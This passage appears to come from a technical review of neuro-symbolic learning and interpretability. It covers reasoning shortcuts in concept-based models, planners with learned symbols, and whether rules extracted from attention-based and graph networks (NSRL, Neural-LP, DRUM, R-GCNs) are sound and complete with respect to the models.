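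The most direct remedy for reasoning shortcuts is to label the symbols. At the junction, correct symbol labels for scenes with only a pedestrian would rule out the swap but leave eight of the 26 shortcuts. In the worst case, removing every shortcut requires labels for every combination of symbols, and the 21 symbols in BDD-OIA have about two million combinations. Another method needs fewer labels: the network classifies new inputs by their similarity to a few typical labeled examples of each symbol. This works only if the examples of each symbol form a distinct group. Large pretrained models can also supply labels, but they sometimes mislabel even basic symbols.

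More varied tasks can reduce the need for symbol labels, as the ambulance rule did. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with a network that learns to read handwritten digits from their sums. It has only two training examples, a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. The network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and both sums would still be correct. Training it to also predict whether the left digit is larger rules out this reading, but the network could still read 3 as 4 and 2 as 1 instead.

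They recommend asking for the product as well as the sum, but this does not leave only the correct reading, as they say it does. Reading 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 still gives 9 and 20. All three questions together rule out every wrong reading, but each further task needs its own labels, and it can be hard to tell in advance which tasks will help.

Richer background knowledge can sometimes do the same without new labels. For example, a designer could add the rule that a traffic light is never red and green at once. If a pedestrian crosses while the light is green, the swapped network turns on both RedLight and GreenLight, which breaks the rule. This works only if the data includes such scenes and GreenLight has the right grounding. Finding a suitable rule also takes expertise, and some tasks, such as adding two digits, cannot be extended this way because their rule is already complete.

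Discrete values remedy leakage but lose information. In the digit experiment, a network that receives only true or false cannot determine whether a 7 is odd. Relational DeepSym's block-moving predictions also became less accurate when its learned symbols had to be discrete.

If shortcuts remain, a network can at least indicate which symbols are unreliable. Suppose the network stops for a pedestrian, but its training doesn't determine which of the two symbols it should use. It should give each symbol a probability of 0.5. But if it treats them as independent, the chance that neither is true is 0.25, so the rules would stop the car with a probability of only 0.75. To avoid this, the network has to represent that exactly one of the symbols is true.

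BEARS achieves this by training several networks, usually five to ten, while encouraging different groundings. One network might map a pedestrian to Pedestrian and another to RedLight. Both would stop the car, so their average does too, but their disagreement makes both symbols uncertain. They would agree on a green light. The method requires extra training and doesn't correct the wrong symbols, but knowing which symbols are uncertain helps people decide what to label first.

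So far, no remedy fully solves the problem on real driving data. According to Marconato and colleagues, symbol labels and typical examples prevented all shortcuts in several simpler tasks, but not in BDD-OIA. Exchanging the symbols' names after training would repair the swap, but renaming can't separate pedestrians from red lights if RedLight is on for both.

### Concept-Grounded World Models

A planner also gets evidence about its symbols from how a scene changes when it acts. Andreoni and colleagues use this evidence in Concept-Grounded World Models (CGWM), the grid-game planner with transition rules written by people. In Two Rooms, the harder of its two games, an agent has to step on a button to open a door, then reach a goal in the other room without touching lava. Each recorded game in the training data has only three yes-or-no labels: whether the agent reached the goal, whether it stepped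 on lava, and whether the door opened. No label shows which cells contain walls, lava or the button.

The remaining information comes from rules in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "next", "eventually" and "always" to ordinary logic. Some rules define valid states, for example by requiring that there is always exactly one agent. Others relate the agent's movements to its surroundings. For example, if the agent is in cell (1,2), moves right and is still in (1,2) at the next step, then cell (1,3) contains a wall or the closed door. Reaching the goal and touching lava both end the game, but the three labels distinguish them.

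CGWM evaluates these formulas with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, so that gradient descent can train the encoder. During training, the degree of "A and B" is the product of the two degrees. "Always" joins all the time steps with "and", while "eventually" joins them with "or". The main part of the training loss has three terms:

- disagreement with the three labels for each game
- violations of the rules about valid states and movements
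- differences between the next state that the transition rules predict and the one the encoder reads from the next image

A rule of the form "if A, then B" is also true when A is false, so the encoder could satisfy the wall rule by placing the agent nowhere. To prevent this, CGWM blocks the gradient through A, so the wall rule can change only where the encoder places walls. Another loss term keeps the symbols from settling near 0 or 1 too early.

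The symbols had an F1 score of 1.00 with 3,200 recorded games of Two Rooms and 0.98 with only 50. With 3,200 games, removing the gradient block lowered the score to 0.25, and removing the term against early settling lowered it to 0.63. NeSy-MM, another neuro-symbolic system, received the same rules and labels but reached only 0.78, so good background knowledge does not guarantee that training will find the right symbols.

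Unlike reasoning shortcuts, these failures can be detected from the training loss. In Ice Slider, the simpler game, seven of ten runs without the term against early settling satisfied the rules, and all seven had perfect symbols. The other three got stuck with rules still violated. The encoder's design probably also helps, because it computes each cell's symbols from that cell's pixels alone and so cannot confuse the contents of different cells. The published ablations keep this restriction, so they don't show how much it contributes.

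To plan, CGWM starts with a random number for each possible action at each time step and converts these numbers into degrees of truth for the actions. Gradient ascent then adjusts the numbers to raise the degree of truth of "the agent eventually reaches the goal". CGWM improves 128 plans in parallel for 300 rounds, adding random noise to explore alternatives. It then carries out the best plan, using no images after the first.

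For planning, the best version computes "and" as the minimum instead of the product. If ten conditions each have a degree of 0.9, their product is 0.35, while their minimum is 0.9. The minimum works badly for training the encoder, with an F1 score of 0.18, probably because its gradient reaches only one symbol at a time.

In Two Rooms, CGWM solved 96.3% of test games like those in training and 88.4% of games with three times as much lava. LeWorldModel, the purely neural planner, rarely reached the goal in the games with extra lava. The table gives the percentage of games solved in four other tests.

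| Test | CGWM | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Two Rooms without lava | 100.0 | 37.8 |
| Two Rooms with a door that keeps opening and closing | 94.9 | 7.2 |
| Ice Slider | 100.0 | 69.1 |
| Ice Slider, using the fewest possible moves | 100.0 | 3.6 |

LeWorldModel had some advantages, including a reward signal for every frame in training and a new image after every five actions. But in the changing-door test, CGWM received new transition rules that described the door, and LeWorldModel received nothing equivalent. That result mainly shows the benefit of rules that people can replace. The result still depends on correct symbols, because the new rules would be of little use if the encoder put the door in the wrong place.

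LeWorldModel's internal state also contained the relevant facts at first. Andreoni and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the true labels and could read the symbols from that state with an F1 score of 1.00. After 40 imagined steps, the score for the agent and the door had fallen to 0.86, while CGWM's stayed at 1.00 because its transition rules are exact.

CGWM needs complete rules, a world without chance events, and images that show everything relevant. A driving planner would have none of these. Andreoni and colleagues note that weaker knowledge may introduce reasoning shortcuts. Finding these shortcuts would require the true symbol labels, which are available from the game simulator but would be missing in real driving.

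### Predicates invented from images

Some systems create their own predicates, so there is no intended meaning to compare them with. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (Gao, Soldà and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, γILP, and tests it on Kandinsky patterns, images of coloured circles, squares and triangles. For example, an image is a "two-pair" if it contains two separate pairs of objects with matching shapes, one pair in the same colour and the other in different colours. γILP receives the images and their classes, but no labels for shapes or colours.

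γILP first uses a pretrained network to turn each object into a vector, then groups similar vectors into clusters. Each variable in a rule stands for one cluster. A nameless predicate such as p1(V, R) is true if the image contains an object from cluster V and one from cluster R. Another network learns which of these predicates indicate the class, and γILP reads the rules from its weights. Finally, a large language model receives sample objects from the clusters and describes what they have in common or how they are related. Its answer becomes the predicate's name.

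On two-pair images, γILP found two rules:

Positive ← p1(V, R)

Positive ← p2(X, Y)

The language model described p1 as "same shape (triangle) with different colors" and p2 as the same relation for circles. γILP then merged them into one rule that labels an image positive if any two objects have the same shape and different colours. This rule covers every two-pair image, but also some others, because it ignores the pair with matching colours.

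The merged rule also no longer matches what the network computes. p1 and p2 each check only whether objects from two particular clusters are present, without comparing shapes or colours. If an image contains two squares of different colours and no triangles or circles, the merged rule applies, but p1 and p2 are both false. Three language models gave equivalent descriptions of the clusters, which makes the names plausible, but all three described the same samples, so their agreement provides little evidence about images outside those clusters.

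The names fit better in simpler tasks. In the task of recognizing images with at least one red object, γILP found one cluster of red squares and another of red circles and triangles. The merged predicate "red" covers the same objects as these clusters, and the resulting rule was correct for every image. The best of ten runs classified all 30 test images correctly, compared with 75% for two-pair images. A name chosen after training is a hypothesis about when a predicate is true that can be tested on new images, such as the one with two squares.

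## Rules read from attention over predicates

Attention weights can be assigned to predicates as well as to objects. A high weight for the relation On means that the network is using that relation at that step, and a person can read the highest-weighted predicates in sequence as a rule. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2021) built an agent this way in *Learning Symbolic Rules for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning* and called the method Neural Symbolic Reinforcement Learning (NSRL).

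The technique came from question answering over knowledge graphs, which are large collections of facts relating pairs of entities. An early system, TensorLog, turned some logical inferences into matrix multiplications, but people had to supply the rules. *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and Cohen, 2017) added an attention mechanism that learns which relations to multiply. *Learn to Explain Efficiently via Neural Logic Inductive Learning* (Yang and Song, 2019) developed this further with transformer-style attention, and Ma and colleagues extended that work from answering queries to choosing actions.

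### Following relations by multiplying matrices

Like the relations in Relational DeepSym, each relation in these systems is a matrix of 1s and 0s with a row and a column for each object. If b1 is on b2 and b2 is on the floor, the matrix for On is:

| On | b1 | b2 | floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b1** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **b2** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **floor** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying this matrix by itself follows the relation for two steps. The entry for b1 and the floor combines the row for b1 with the column for the floor, giving 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, which means that b1 is on something that is on the floor. Every other entry is 0, so no other pair is related this way. The multiplication evaluates the rule body On(X, Y), On(Y, Z) for every X and Z at once.

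A property such as Top is represented by a matrix with 1s only on the diagonal, so Top(b1) becomes Top(b1, b1). Multiplying Top by On keeps On's row for b1 and sets its row for b2 to zero, because b2 is covered.

These products can express only chain-like rules, in which each atom starts with the variable that ended the previous one:

Head(X, Z) ← R₁(X, Y₁), R₂(Y₁, Y₂), …, Rₙ(Yₙ₋₁, Z)

### Two sets of attention weights

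NSRL has to determine which predicate to use at each step and how many steps to take. It makes both choices softly, so that gradient descent can train them:

M(t) = Σ over predicates k of a(t, k) Pₖ

K = Σ over lengths L of w(L) × M(1) M(2) … M(L)

Here Pₖ is the matrix for predicate k, a(t, k) is the attention weight on that predicate at step t, and w(L) is the attention weight on chains of length L. Each entry of K is a score for one pair of objects. Chains could have up to four steps in the experiments.

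A transformer computes both sets of weights from the current state. Its input tokens are the predicates, each represented by its matrix flattened into a vector.

For an example with the four-block tower, which has b1 at the top and b4 at the bottom, take these weights on the predicates:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **On** | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Let the weights on chains of one, two and three steps be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, with nothing on four. To read off a rule, Ma and colleagues multiply the predicate weights along a chain, multiply the result by the weight on that length, and call it the rule's confidence. For the chain Top, On, On, this is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.45. The corresponding rule is

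Move(X, Z) ← Top(X, X), On(X, Y), On(Y, Z)

In the tower, this chain leads from b1 to b3. The two-step chain On, On also leads there and contributes 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.04. The network receives only the total score for b1 and b3, which is 0.49.

"Confidence" is a misleading name for the product. If each set of weights sums to 1, the confidences of all possible chains also sum to 1, so a confidence is a share of the available weight rather than the probability that the rule is correct. The weights select only the body of the rule. The head is Move because that is the agent's only kind of action, and the weights don't determine whether a high score for b1 and b3 makes moving b1 onto b3 more or less likely.

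That depends on the last part of the agent, a multilayer perceptron, which is an ordinary neural network without attention. It takes K and produces a value for every possible Move atom, and the agent uses these values to choose its action.

### Montezuma's Revenge and Blocks World

Ma and colleagues first tested NSRL on the opening room of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with few rewards. The player gets 100 points for fetching a key and 300 more for taking it through a door. NSRL chose only the next destination, such as a ladder or the key, and a separate neural network controlled the player's movements. The researchers defined six locations and six predicates by hand and assumed a pretrained system that could tell from the image which atoms were true.

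NSRL was compared with two agents that used the same kind of movement controller. HDQN chose destinations with a neural network, and SDRL used a symbolic planner with a hand-written model of how actions change the state. All three reached the full 400 points. NSRL and HDQN took about 1.8 million steps. SDRL took nearly 1.5 million, but it needed more expert knowledge than NSRL.

The Blocks World experiments had three tasks: spreading a column of blocks over the floor (UNSTACK), building a column (STACK), and putting one particular block on another (ON). NSRL was trained with four blocks and tested with up to seven. An agent loses 0.02 per move and gains 1 for finishing, so the best possible return for unstacking four blocks, which takes three moves, is 0.940. The table gives average returns over 1,000 games. Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning (NLRL), Jiang and Luo's method, trains weights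 on candidate clauses. The last comparison is a plain multilayer perceptron (MLP).

| Task | NSRL | NLRL | MLP | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSTACK, training | 0.939 | 0.935 | 0.934 | 0.940 |
| UNSTACK, two columns | 0.960 | 0.956 | −0.951 | 0.960 |
| UNSTACK, 5 blocks | 0.919 | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.920 |
| UNSTACK, 7 blocks | 0.864 | 0.855 | 0.762 | 0.880 |
| STACK, training | 0.940 | 0.889 | 0.937 | 0.940 |
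| STACK, 7 blocks | 0.826 | 0.791 | −0.923 | 0.880 |
| ON, training | 0.917 | 0.913 | 0.512 | 0.920 |
| ON, 7 blocks | 0.798 | 0.839 | −0.980 | 0.860 |

NSRL performed about as well as NLRL, slightly better in stacking and slightly worse in the ON task with more blocks. It used 2.7 GB of memory, compared with 7.3 GB for NLRL, and its test runs took 1.2 hours, compared with 5.4. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the attention module avoids storing all the rules.

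Good results on larger towers are weaker evidence of rule use than they seem, because the plain network, which has no logical component, also unstacked seven blocks, with a return of 0.762. In Jiang and Luo's experiments, a similar network failed completely on towers of five or more blocks. One likely reason for the difference is that Ma and colleagues varied which four of the seven blocks appeared in training, so their networks had been trained on every block.

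### The seven published rules

With On, Top and GoalOn as predicates, there are 120 possible chains of up to four steps. Ma and colleagues selected some of those with the highest weights by hand and published five rules for Blocks World and two for Montezuma's Revenge:

1. Move(X, Y) ← GoalOn(X, Y)
2. Move(X, Z) ← Top(X, X), On(X, Y), On(Y, Z)
3. Move(X, M) ← On(X, Y), On(Y, Z), On(Z, M)
4. Move(X, Y) ← Top(X, X), GoalOn(X, Y), Top(Y, Y)
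5. Move(X, Z) ← On(X, Y), GoalOn(Y, X), On(X, Y), On(Y, Z)
6. Move(man, key) ← WithoutObject(man, key)
7. Move(man, door) ← WithObject(man, key), KeyToDoor(key, door)

The paper says that the rules "are not always true and need to be selected by a human", but that they give some interpretation of why the agent chose an action. It does not report how often the rules predict the agent's moves.

Several of the rules look sensible. Under rule 4, a block goes to its goal if both it and its destination are uncovered, and under rule 7, the player goes to the door after getting the key. The rules look sensible partly because the designers introduced KeyToDoor to express that the key opens the door. Rule 6 is less specific than the agent's behaviour. The learned route to the key has three stages, and the player lacks the key throughout, so the rule does not explain why the agent goes elsewhere first.

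Rule 5 doesn't quite match the calculation behind it. As printed, its first and third atoms involve the same two blocks, but a matrix product does not require a chain to return to the block where it started. For example, let c be on a, b on d, and d on the floor, with the goal of putting a on b. The chain On(c, a), GoalOn(a, b), On(b, d), On(d, floor) exists, so the product supports moving c to the floor, which is useful because it uncovers a. The printed rule does not allow this move, since c and b are different blocks.

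### Applying the rules to the tower

The paper does not apply the rules to a particular state, but this is easy to do by hand. Rules 2 and 3 are the only Blocks World rules that don't refer to a goal, so only they could explain unstacking. At the start, rule 2 gives Move(b1, b3). Rule 3 follows On for three steps, which leads from b1 to b4 and from b2 to the floor, so it gives Move(b1, b4) and Move(b2, floor).

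None of these moves is possible. In Jiang and Luo's environment, which Ma and colleagues also used, a covered block cannot move or have another block placed on it. Here b2 would have to move, and b3 and b4 would each have to receive a block, but all three are covered. The only move that works is b1 to the floor, which neither rule gives.

The rules do better once b1 is on the floor:

| Blocks already on the floor | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Move needed |
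|---|---|---|---|
| b4 only | b1 onto b3 (impossible) | b1 onto b4, b2 to floor (both impossible) | b1 to floor |
| b1 and b4 | b2 onto b4 (impossible) | b2 to floor | b2 to floor |
| b1, b2 and b4 | b3 to floor | None | b3 to floor |

Together, the rules give two of the three moves needed, along with four impossible ones. The paper does not state which task produced the rules, but the ON task also starts from a single column in training, so its first move is the same. The STACK task is an unlikely source, because rules 2 and 3 take columns apart.

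The agent's return of 0.939 corresponds to an average of 3.05 moves, and the minimum is three, so the agent must have started by moving the top block to the floor in well over 90% of games. Someone who predicted its first move from rules 2 and 3 would almost always have been wrong.

### Why the rules and the moves differ

Gaps in the published list cannot explain the results with taller towers, though the list may omit a chain of four On atoms that leads from b1 to the floor and that the agent weighted highly. With five blocks, the top block is five steps above the floor, but chains have at most four. The entry of K for that block and the floor is therefore zero, whatever the attention weights are. The agent still had an average return of 0.919, or 4.05 moves when four is the minimum, so it almost always started by moving the top block to the floor.

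The multilayer perceptron must have produced the high value for that move from other entries of K. For example, it could learn to detect a topmost block from the diagonal of K, where Top appears, and to favour moving any such block to the floor. That would be a good policy, but it would be stored in the perceptron's weights, so no rule read from the attention weights would reveal it. The published experiments do not test whether setting a chain's weight to zero changes the action.

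The attention weights also change with the state. Rule 3 is useful after b1 has reached the floor, and it may have had a high weight only then. If so, its printed form omits a condition. Listing high-weight chains without the states that produced them therefore makes the rules look more general than the weights support.

Chains cannot express some simple policies. When all the blocks are on the floor, no sequence of On and Top atoms leads from one block to another. Every move that puts one block on another therefore scores zero, even though the STACK task requires these moves and NSRL achieved the best possible return on it in training. The rule "move any topmost block onto any other topmost block" has the body Top(X), Top(Y), which is not a chain because nothing connects X and Y. Ma and colleagues suggested allowing rules with branches as future work.

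### Rules with branches and negation

*GLIDR* (Johnson, Kerce and Fekri, 2025) develops such rules for knowledge graphs. Each pair of variables in a GLIDR rule has its own set of weights over the predicates. One of these predicates is always true, and choosing it leaves the pair unconstrained. A variable can therefore appear in several atoms, and the rule can branch or form a loop. GLIDR keeps a list of possible objects for each variable and repeatedly lowers the values of those that violate a relation. The earlier systems instead count paths and mix different chains, which, Johnson and colleagues point out, makes it hard to extract rules that reflect the model's behaviour.

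They also measured how much performance dropped when extracted rules replaced the graded weights. The task was to complete facts by answering questions such as "who is the niece of this person?" The table gives the percentage of questions for which the correct answer ranked first.

| Dataset | Graded weights | Extracted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Family relations | 93.2 | 68.4 |
| Australian kinship terms | 73.5 | 61.7 |
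| Medical concepts | 87.8 | 71.2 |

The rules kept most of the performance but lost some because the attention weights were not concentrated on single predicates. One extracted rule for "niece" contains the condition "aunt or uncle" because the weight was divided between the two. Its other conditions require that person to be someone's brother, so the rule misses every aunt.

Branching rules can also use matrix products. *Generating Graph-Like Logical Rules for Knowledge Graph Reasoning via Diffusion Models* (2026) splits a branching rule into chains, multiplies the matrices for each chain, and keeps the pairs of objects that satisfy every chain.

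*ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) replaces "and" and "or" with attention. For each rule, every candidate predicate has three weights, which determine whether the rule includes it, negates it or leaves it out. To compute "and", ANDRE takes a weighted average of the predicates' values in which smaller values get much larger weights, so the result is close to the minimum. "Or" favours larger values in the same way. These operations compute the output directly from the weighted predicates, so no multilayer perceptron is needed.

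ANDRE found fully accurate rules for all ten standard tasks, including "grandparent" and "even number". In tests with deliberately wrong labels, it recovered 9 of 14 target rules. Replacing its attention with products reduced average accuracy from 0.92 to 0.76. However, it needs a table of values for all candidate atoms, works best with shallow rules, and uses a threshold to decide which weights count. Sharifi and colleagues tested it on labelled examples, not on a planner, where each action affects the states that follow.

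### Rules extracted from ordinary transformers

Other researchers extract rules from transformers without building relations into the attention. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025) extracts operators for planning problems, including Blocks World. On long test sequences, standard transformers generalized poorly, while the operators extracted from them were almost perfect. This makes the operators the better world model, but it also means they don't accurately describe how the transformers behave on those sequences.

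In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for pairs of words that activate a given feature in the output of an attention head in GPT-2 small. For example, one feature becomes active at "then" if "If" appeared earlier. On held-out text, such rules approximated many features well in early layers but were less accurate in later layers. Many features also had distractors, which are words that receive attention but make the feature less active. Attention weights alone cannot distinguish distractors from words that activate the feature, because a word's effect also depends on its value vector. Similarly, a high-weight chain in NSRL may count for or against a move, depending on the perceptron.

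The most complete conversion so far replaces an entire transformer with logic. In *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) work backwards from the output through six layers, replacing each with rules over true-or-false predicates. The resulting circuit classifies text on its own, and a person can trace any of its decisions exactly. In one example, the circuit classifies a tweet as sad largely because attention selects "exhausted" and "cry".

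Whether the circuit explains the original network depends on how often the two agree. When classifying the emotion of tweets, the better version of the circuit matched one network in 71.0% of cases and another in 75.2%. A model that only counts words matched them in 65.3% and 68.7%. When Li and colleagues converted only the network's last layer, agreement averaged about 92% over five tasks.

They also fitted the circuit only to training examples that the original network had classified correctly. This made the circuit more accurate, but the rules were never fitted to the network's mistakes, which are often the decisions that most need an explanation.

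## When extracted rules match the model's own inferences

Agreement on a test set, such as Li and colleagues measured for their logic circuit, does not guarantee agreement on other inputs. For some models, researchers can prove a relationship between the rules and the model that holds for every possible input.

### Agreement on every dataset

Most of the proofs concern knowledge graphs, where a model receives a dataset D of facts and predicts further facts. Let M(D) be the facts the model predicts and R(D) the facts that a set of rules derives in one pass. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022), in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, use these definitions:

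- R is sound for M if R(D) ⊆ M(D) for every dataset D.
- R is complete for M if M(D) ⊆ R(D) for every dataset D.

Rules that are both sound and complete are equivalent to the model, meaning that they produce the same outputs from the same inputs, though they may reach a conclusion by different steps. Tena Cucala and colleagues call such rules faithful. They use the term in an all-or-nothing sense, while Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

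Rules can have perfect fidelity on a test set and still be neither sound nor complete. They are unsound if, on even one dataset outside the test set, they derive a fact that the model does not. Many studies nevertheless report only fidelity. For example, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, find a minimal set of features that fixes a network's prediction for each node of a graph, train decision trees on these sets and read rules from the trees. The rules had high fidelity on benchmarks, but this does not prove that they are sound. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, adds that "fidelity" and "completeness" in this literature often refer to agreement with the training data, not with the network.

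Sometimes a proof is possible. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) describes a learned circuit that determines whether one node of a graph can reach another within six edges. The researchers wrote the circuit as a formula and proved that the formula and the intended relation each contain the other. With exact arithmetic, the circuit is therefore correct on every finite graph in its domain.

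### Adding up matches

Neural Symbolic Reinforcement Learning (NSRL) descends from Neural-LP, a system with attention over relations that Yang, Yang and Cohen introduced in 2017. DRUM, a 2019 successor to Neural-LP, runs several similar models side by side and adds their outputs. Tena Cucala and colleagues analysed the rules extracted from Neural-LP, and Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues did the same for DRUM in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (2024).

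Both systems multiply relation matrices, and the product counts the paths between two objects. DRUM's score for a possible fact about x and y is

score(x, y) = Σ over chains r of w(r) × n(r, x, y)

Here w(r) is the model's weight for chain r, and n(r, x, y) is the number of ways to match the chain to the data between x and y. DRUM predicts the fact if the score exceeds a threshold β. A plain rule applies if there is at least one match, and further matches make no difference.

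Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that suggests diagnoses. It has a weight of 1 on Contact at the first step, a weight of 1 on Diagnose at the second, zeros everywhere else, and a threshold β of 1.5. Alice's score for flu is then the number of her contacts who have flu. The model predicts flu for her if Bob and Carol both have it, which gives a score of 2, but predicts nothing if only Bob has it, which gives a score of 1.

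To extract rules, DRUM gives each chain a confidence, which here is 1 × 1 = 1, and outputs the chains whose confidence exceeds an extraction threshold γ. The user can choose γ separately from β. With γ = 0.5, the output is

Diagnose(X, Y) ← Contact(X, Z), Diagnose(Z, Y)

This rule is unsound because it derives flu for Alice from Bob alone. With γ = 1.5, DRUM outputs no rule, so the diagnosis after two infected contacts has no explanation. No other value of γ helps, because DRUM either outputs the rule or omits it.

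Every attention weight in this model is exactly 0 or 1, so the problem here does not come from divided weights, which made the rules that Johnson and colleagues extracted less accurate.

The same arithmetic could produce a dangerous planner. Suppose a car's planner multiplies the matrices for Near and InLane, and brakes if the score for the car and its lane exceeds 1.5. It brakes for two nearby vehicles in the lane but drives on towards a single one. A low extraction threshold gives the rule

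Brake(X, Y) ← Near(X, Z), InLane(Z, Y)

The rule looks sensible but conceals the fault. If engineers tested it only in heavy traffic, with at least two vehicles always close by, its fidelity would be perfect. With γ = 1.5, they would get no rule, even for the moments when the car brakes.

### What an extraction threshold can guarantee

Tena Cucala and colleagues prove that the extracted rules are sound whenever γ is at least β. All the weights are non-negative and each rule's confidence is one term of the model's sum, so if that term alone exceeds β, the whole sum does too. When γ is below β, the rules can be unsound. Wang and colleagues prove the same for DRUM.

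Completeness is harder, because for some models no set of plain rules is equivalent, whatever procedure produces it. The proof works by merging two objects, as the flu example shows. Suppose some plain rules derive Alice's flu when Bob and Carol are both infected, and do not mention Carol by name. If we replace Carol with Bob throughout the data, every match of a rule body still holds, because plain rules don't require two variables to stand for different people. The rules therefore also derive Alice's flu from Bob alone, where the model predicts nothing, so they are unsound.

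The weights of different chains can also add up. If two chains each have a weight of 0.4 and the threshold β is 0.5, neither passes alone, but the model predicts the fact when both match. A plain rule containing both bodies would describe this case, but the standard extraction procedure misses it because it outputs only single chains.

In practice, rules extracted with γ = β account for few of the predictions. Tena Cucala and colleagues tested them on 12 benchmarks. On those based on FB15K-237 and NELL-995, two collections of general facts, the rules often derived less than 3% as many facts as Neural-LP predicted. On those based on WN18RR, a collection of relations between word meanings, the figure was typically between 5% and 30%. With β at 0.5, the rules derived nothing on any benchmark. The confidence of a three-step rule in Neural-LP is a product of seven weights, so even if each weight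 is 0.5, the confidence is only about 0.008. For DRUM, Wang and colleagues found that the rules covered less than 7% of the predictions.

### Counting in the rules or removing it from the model

A richer rule language solves the problem without changing the model. Wang and colleagues allow rules to require that two variables stand for different objects:

Diagnose(X, Y) ← Contact(X, Z₁), Diagnose(Z₁, Y), Contact(X, Z₂), Diagnose(Z₂, Y), Z₁ ≠ Z₂

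They prove that every DRUM model has an equivalent set of rules of this kind, and they give an algorithm that finds it. Extracting the rules doesn't change the model, so its accuracy stays the same. But the rules can be long and numerous. A two-atom chain with a weight of 0.01 needs 51 matches to pass a threshold of 0.5 by itself, and a rule that requires 51 matches contains 51 copies of the chain and 1,275 inequalities. The algorithm also has to consider combinations of chains. With three relations, each of which DRUM can follow forwards or backwards, there are 42 chains of one or two atoms. Allowing up to two matches for each two-atom chain and one for each single atom already gives about ten billion billion combinations.

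Wang and colleagues therefore offer a practical version for a fixed dataset. For each fact the model predicts, the method counts the matches that are present and writes a rule with those counts. The rules are sound on all data, and together they derive every prediction on the chosen dataset. The method took less than three minutes on each benchmark. An engineer could perhaps do the same for a log of driving scenes, but a new scene might need a new rule.

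The alternative is to stop the model from counting matches. Tena Cucala and colleagues replaced the sums in Neural-LP with maximums, so that two matches score no higher than one match. They prove that the usual extraction with γ = β always gives rules equivalent to the resulting model, max-Neural-LP. In the flu example, however, a model with maximums never diagnoses flu if β is 1.5, and diagnoses it after a single infected contact if β is 0.5. The explanation becomes exact because the model can no longer require two infected contacts for a diagnosis.

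The restriction did little harm overall. Max-Neural-LP had a higher F1 score than Neural-LP on 11 of the 12 benchmarks. On two of the WN18RR benchmarks, though, its accuracy was much lower than Neural-LP's (26.8% against 48.4%, and 17.0% against 46.0%). Neither system was useful on those two, since half the test facts were false and a model that predicted nothing would have been 50% accurate.

Wang and colleagues restricted DRUM in two steps. SMDRUM takes the maximum over matches but still adds the outputs of its sub-models, so a prediction can depend on several different chains. MMDRUM also takes the maximum over the sub-models, so a prediction can depend on only one chain. MMDRUM cannot represent the rule that people are citizens of a country if they were born there and live there. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and each of the top three rows is an average over four benchmarks.

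| Benchmarks | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237 | 58 | 54 | 54 |
| NELL-995 | 72 | 71 | 65 |
| WN18RR | 75 | 67 | 58 |
| Family relations | 90 | 90 | 93 |

Extracting equivalent rules from MMDRUM took less than three minutes per benchmark. Full extraction from SMDRUM is still slow because of the combinations of chains, so Wang and colleagues stopped it after a fixed time. On family relations, the most restricted model was the most accurate. Many of the extra rules SMDRUM learned there looked irrelevant, which suggests overfitting.

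### Negative weights and averages

In Neural-LP and DRUM, as with plain rules, new facts can add predictions but never remove them. Graph neural networks, which update each object's vector with information from related objects, often have negative weights, so a new fact can remove a prediction.

*Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (Morris, Tena Cucala et al., 2024) describes an R-GCN, a widely used type of graph network, trained on data generated mostly by rules of the form "if R(x, y), then S(x, y)". The network was 99.66% accurate on the test set, yet no plain rule was sound for it. For every kind of fact the network could predict, Morris and colleagues found a pattern of extra facts that lowers the prediction's score without limit. Adding enough of these facts to any dataset where a rule applies cancels the prediction and so refutes the rule. When they set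 negative weights to zero during training, the network was 99.67% accurate, and 98% of the rules used to generate the data were sound for it.

Removing negative weights suits data without exceptions, but driving has many. For example, a car can go at a green light unless a pedestrian is crossing. In *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, Morris and Horrocks (2025) applied the restriction to networks that average the vectors of related objects. Accuracy rose on three standard benchmarks, in one case from 75.2% to 93.4%, but fell from 86.2% to 71.6% on data generated partly by rules with "unless".

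Averaging can also let a model compute conditions that first-order logic cannot express. Morris and Horrocks describe a network that predicts a property for an object if at least half of its neighbours have that property. No first-order formula expresses this condition for neighbourhoods of every size. First-order rules would also fail to fully capture a planner that slows down when at least half the nearby vehicles are braking, even if the rules could count to any fixed number.

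Individual predictions can still have sound explanations. Morris and Horrocks construct a sound rule for any prediction of an averaging network with non-negative weights. The rule describes the object's surroundings, including the exact number of neighbours. On a dataset about universities, these rules had 25 conditions on average. The average fell to 11 when they first checked for a simpler sound rule.

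Some of the sound rules were absurd. One network had learned that everything is a publication, so the rule accurately described the network even though universities are not publications. Networks trained this way still averaged 91.5% accuracy on the test set. Soundness depends on whether a rule agrees with the model, so sound rules can reveal mistakes that a more plausible explanation would hide. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025) extends this kind of extraction to graph networks that end in a scoring function, a popular design for completing knowledge graphs.

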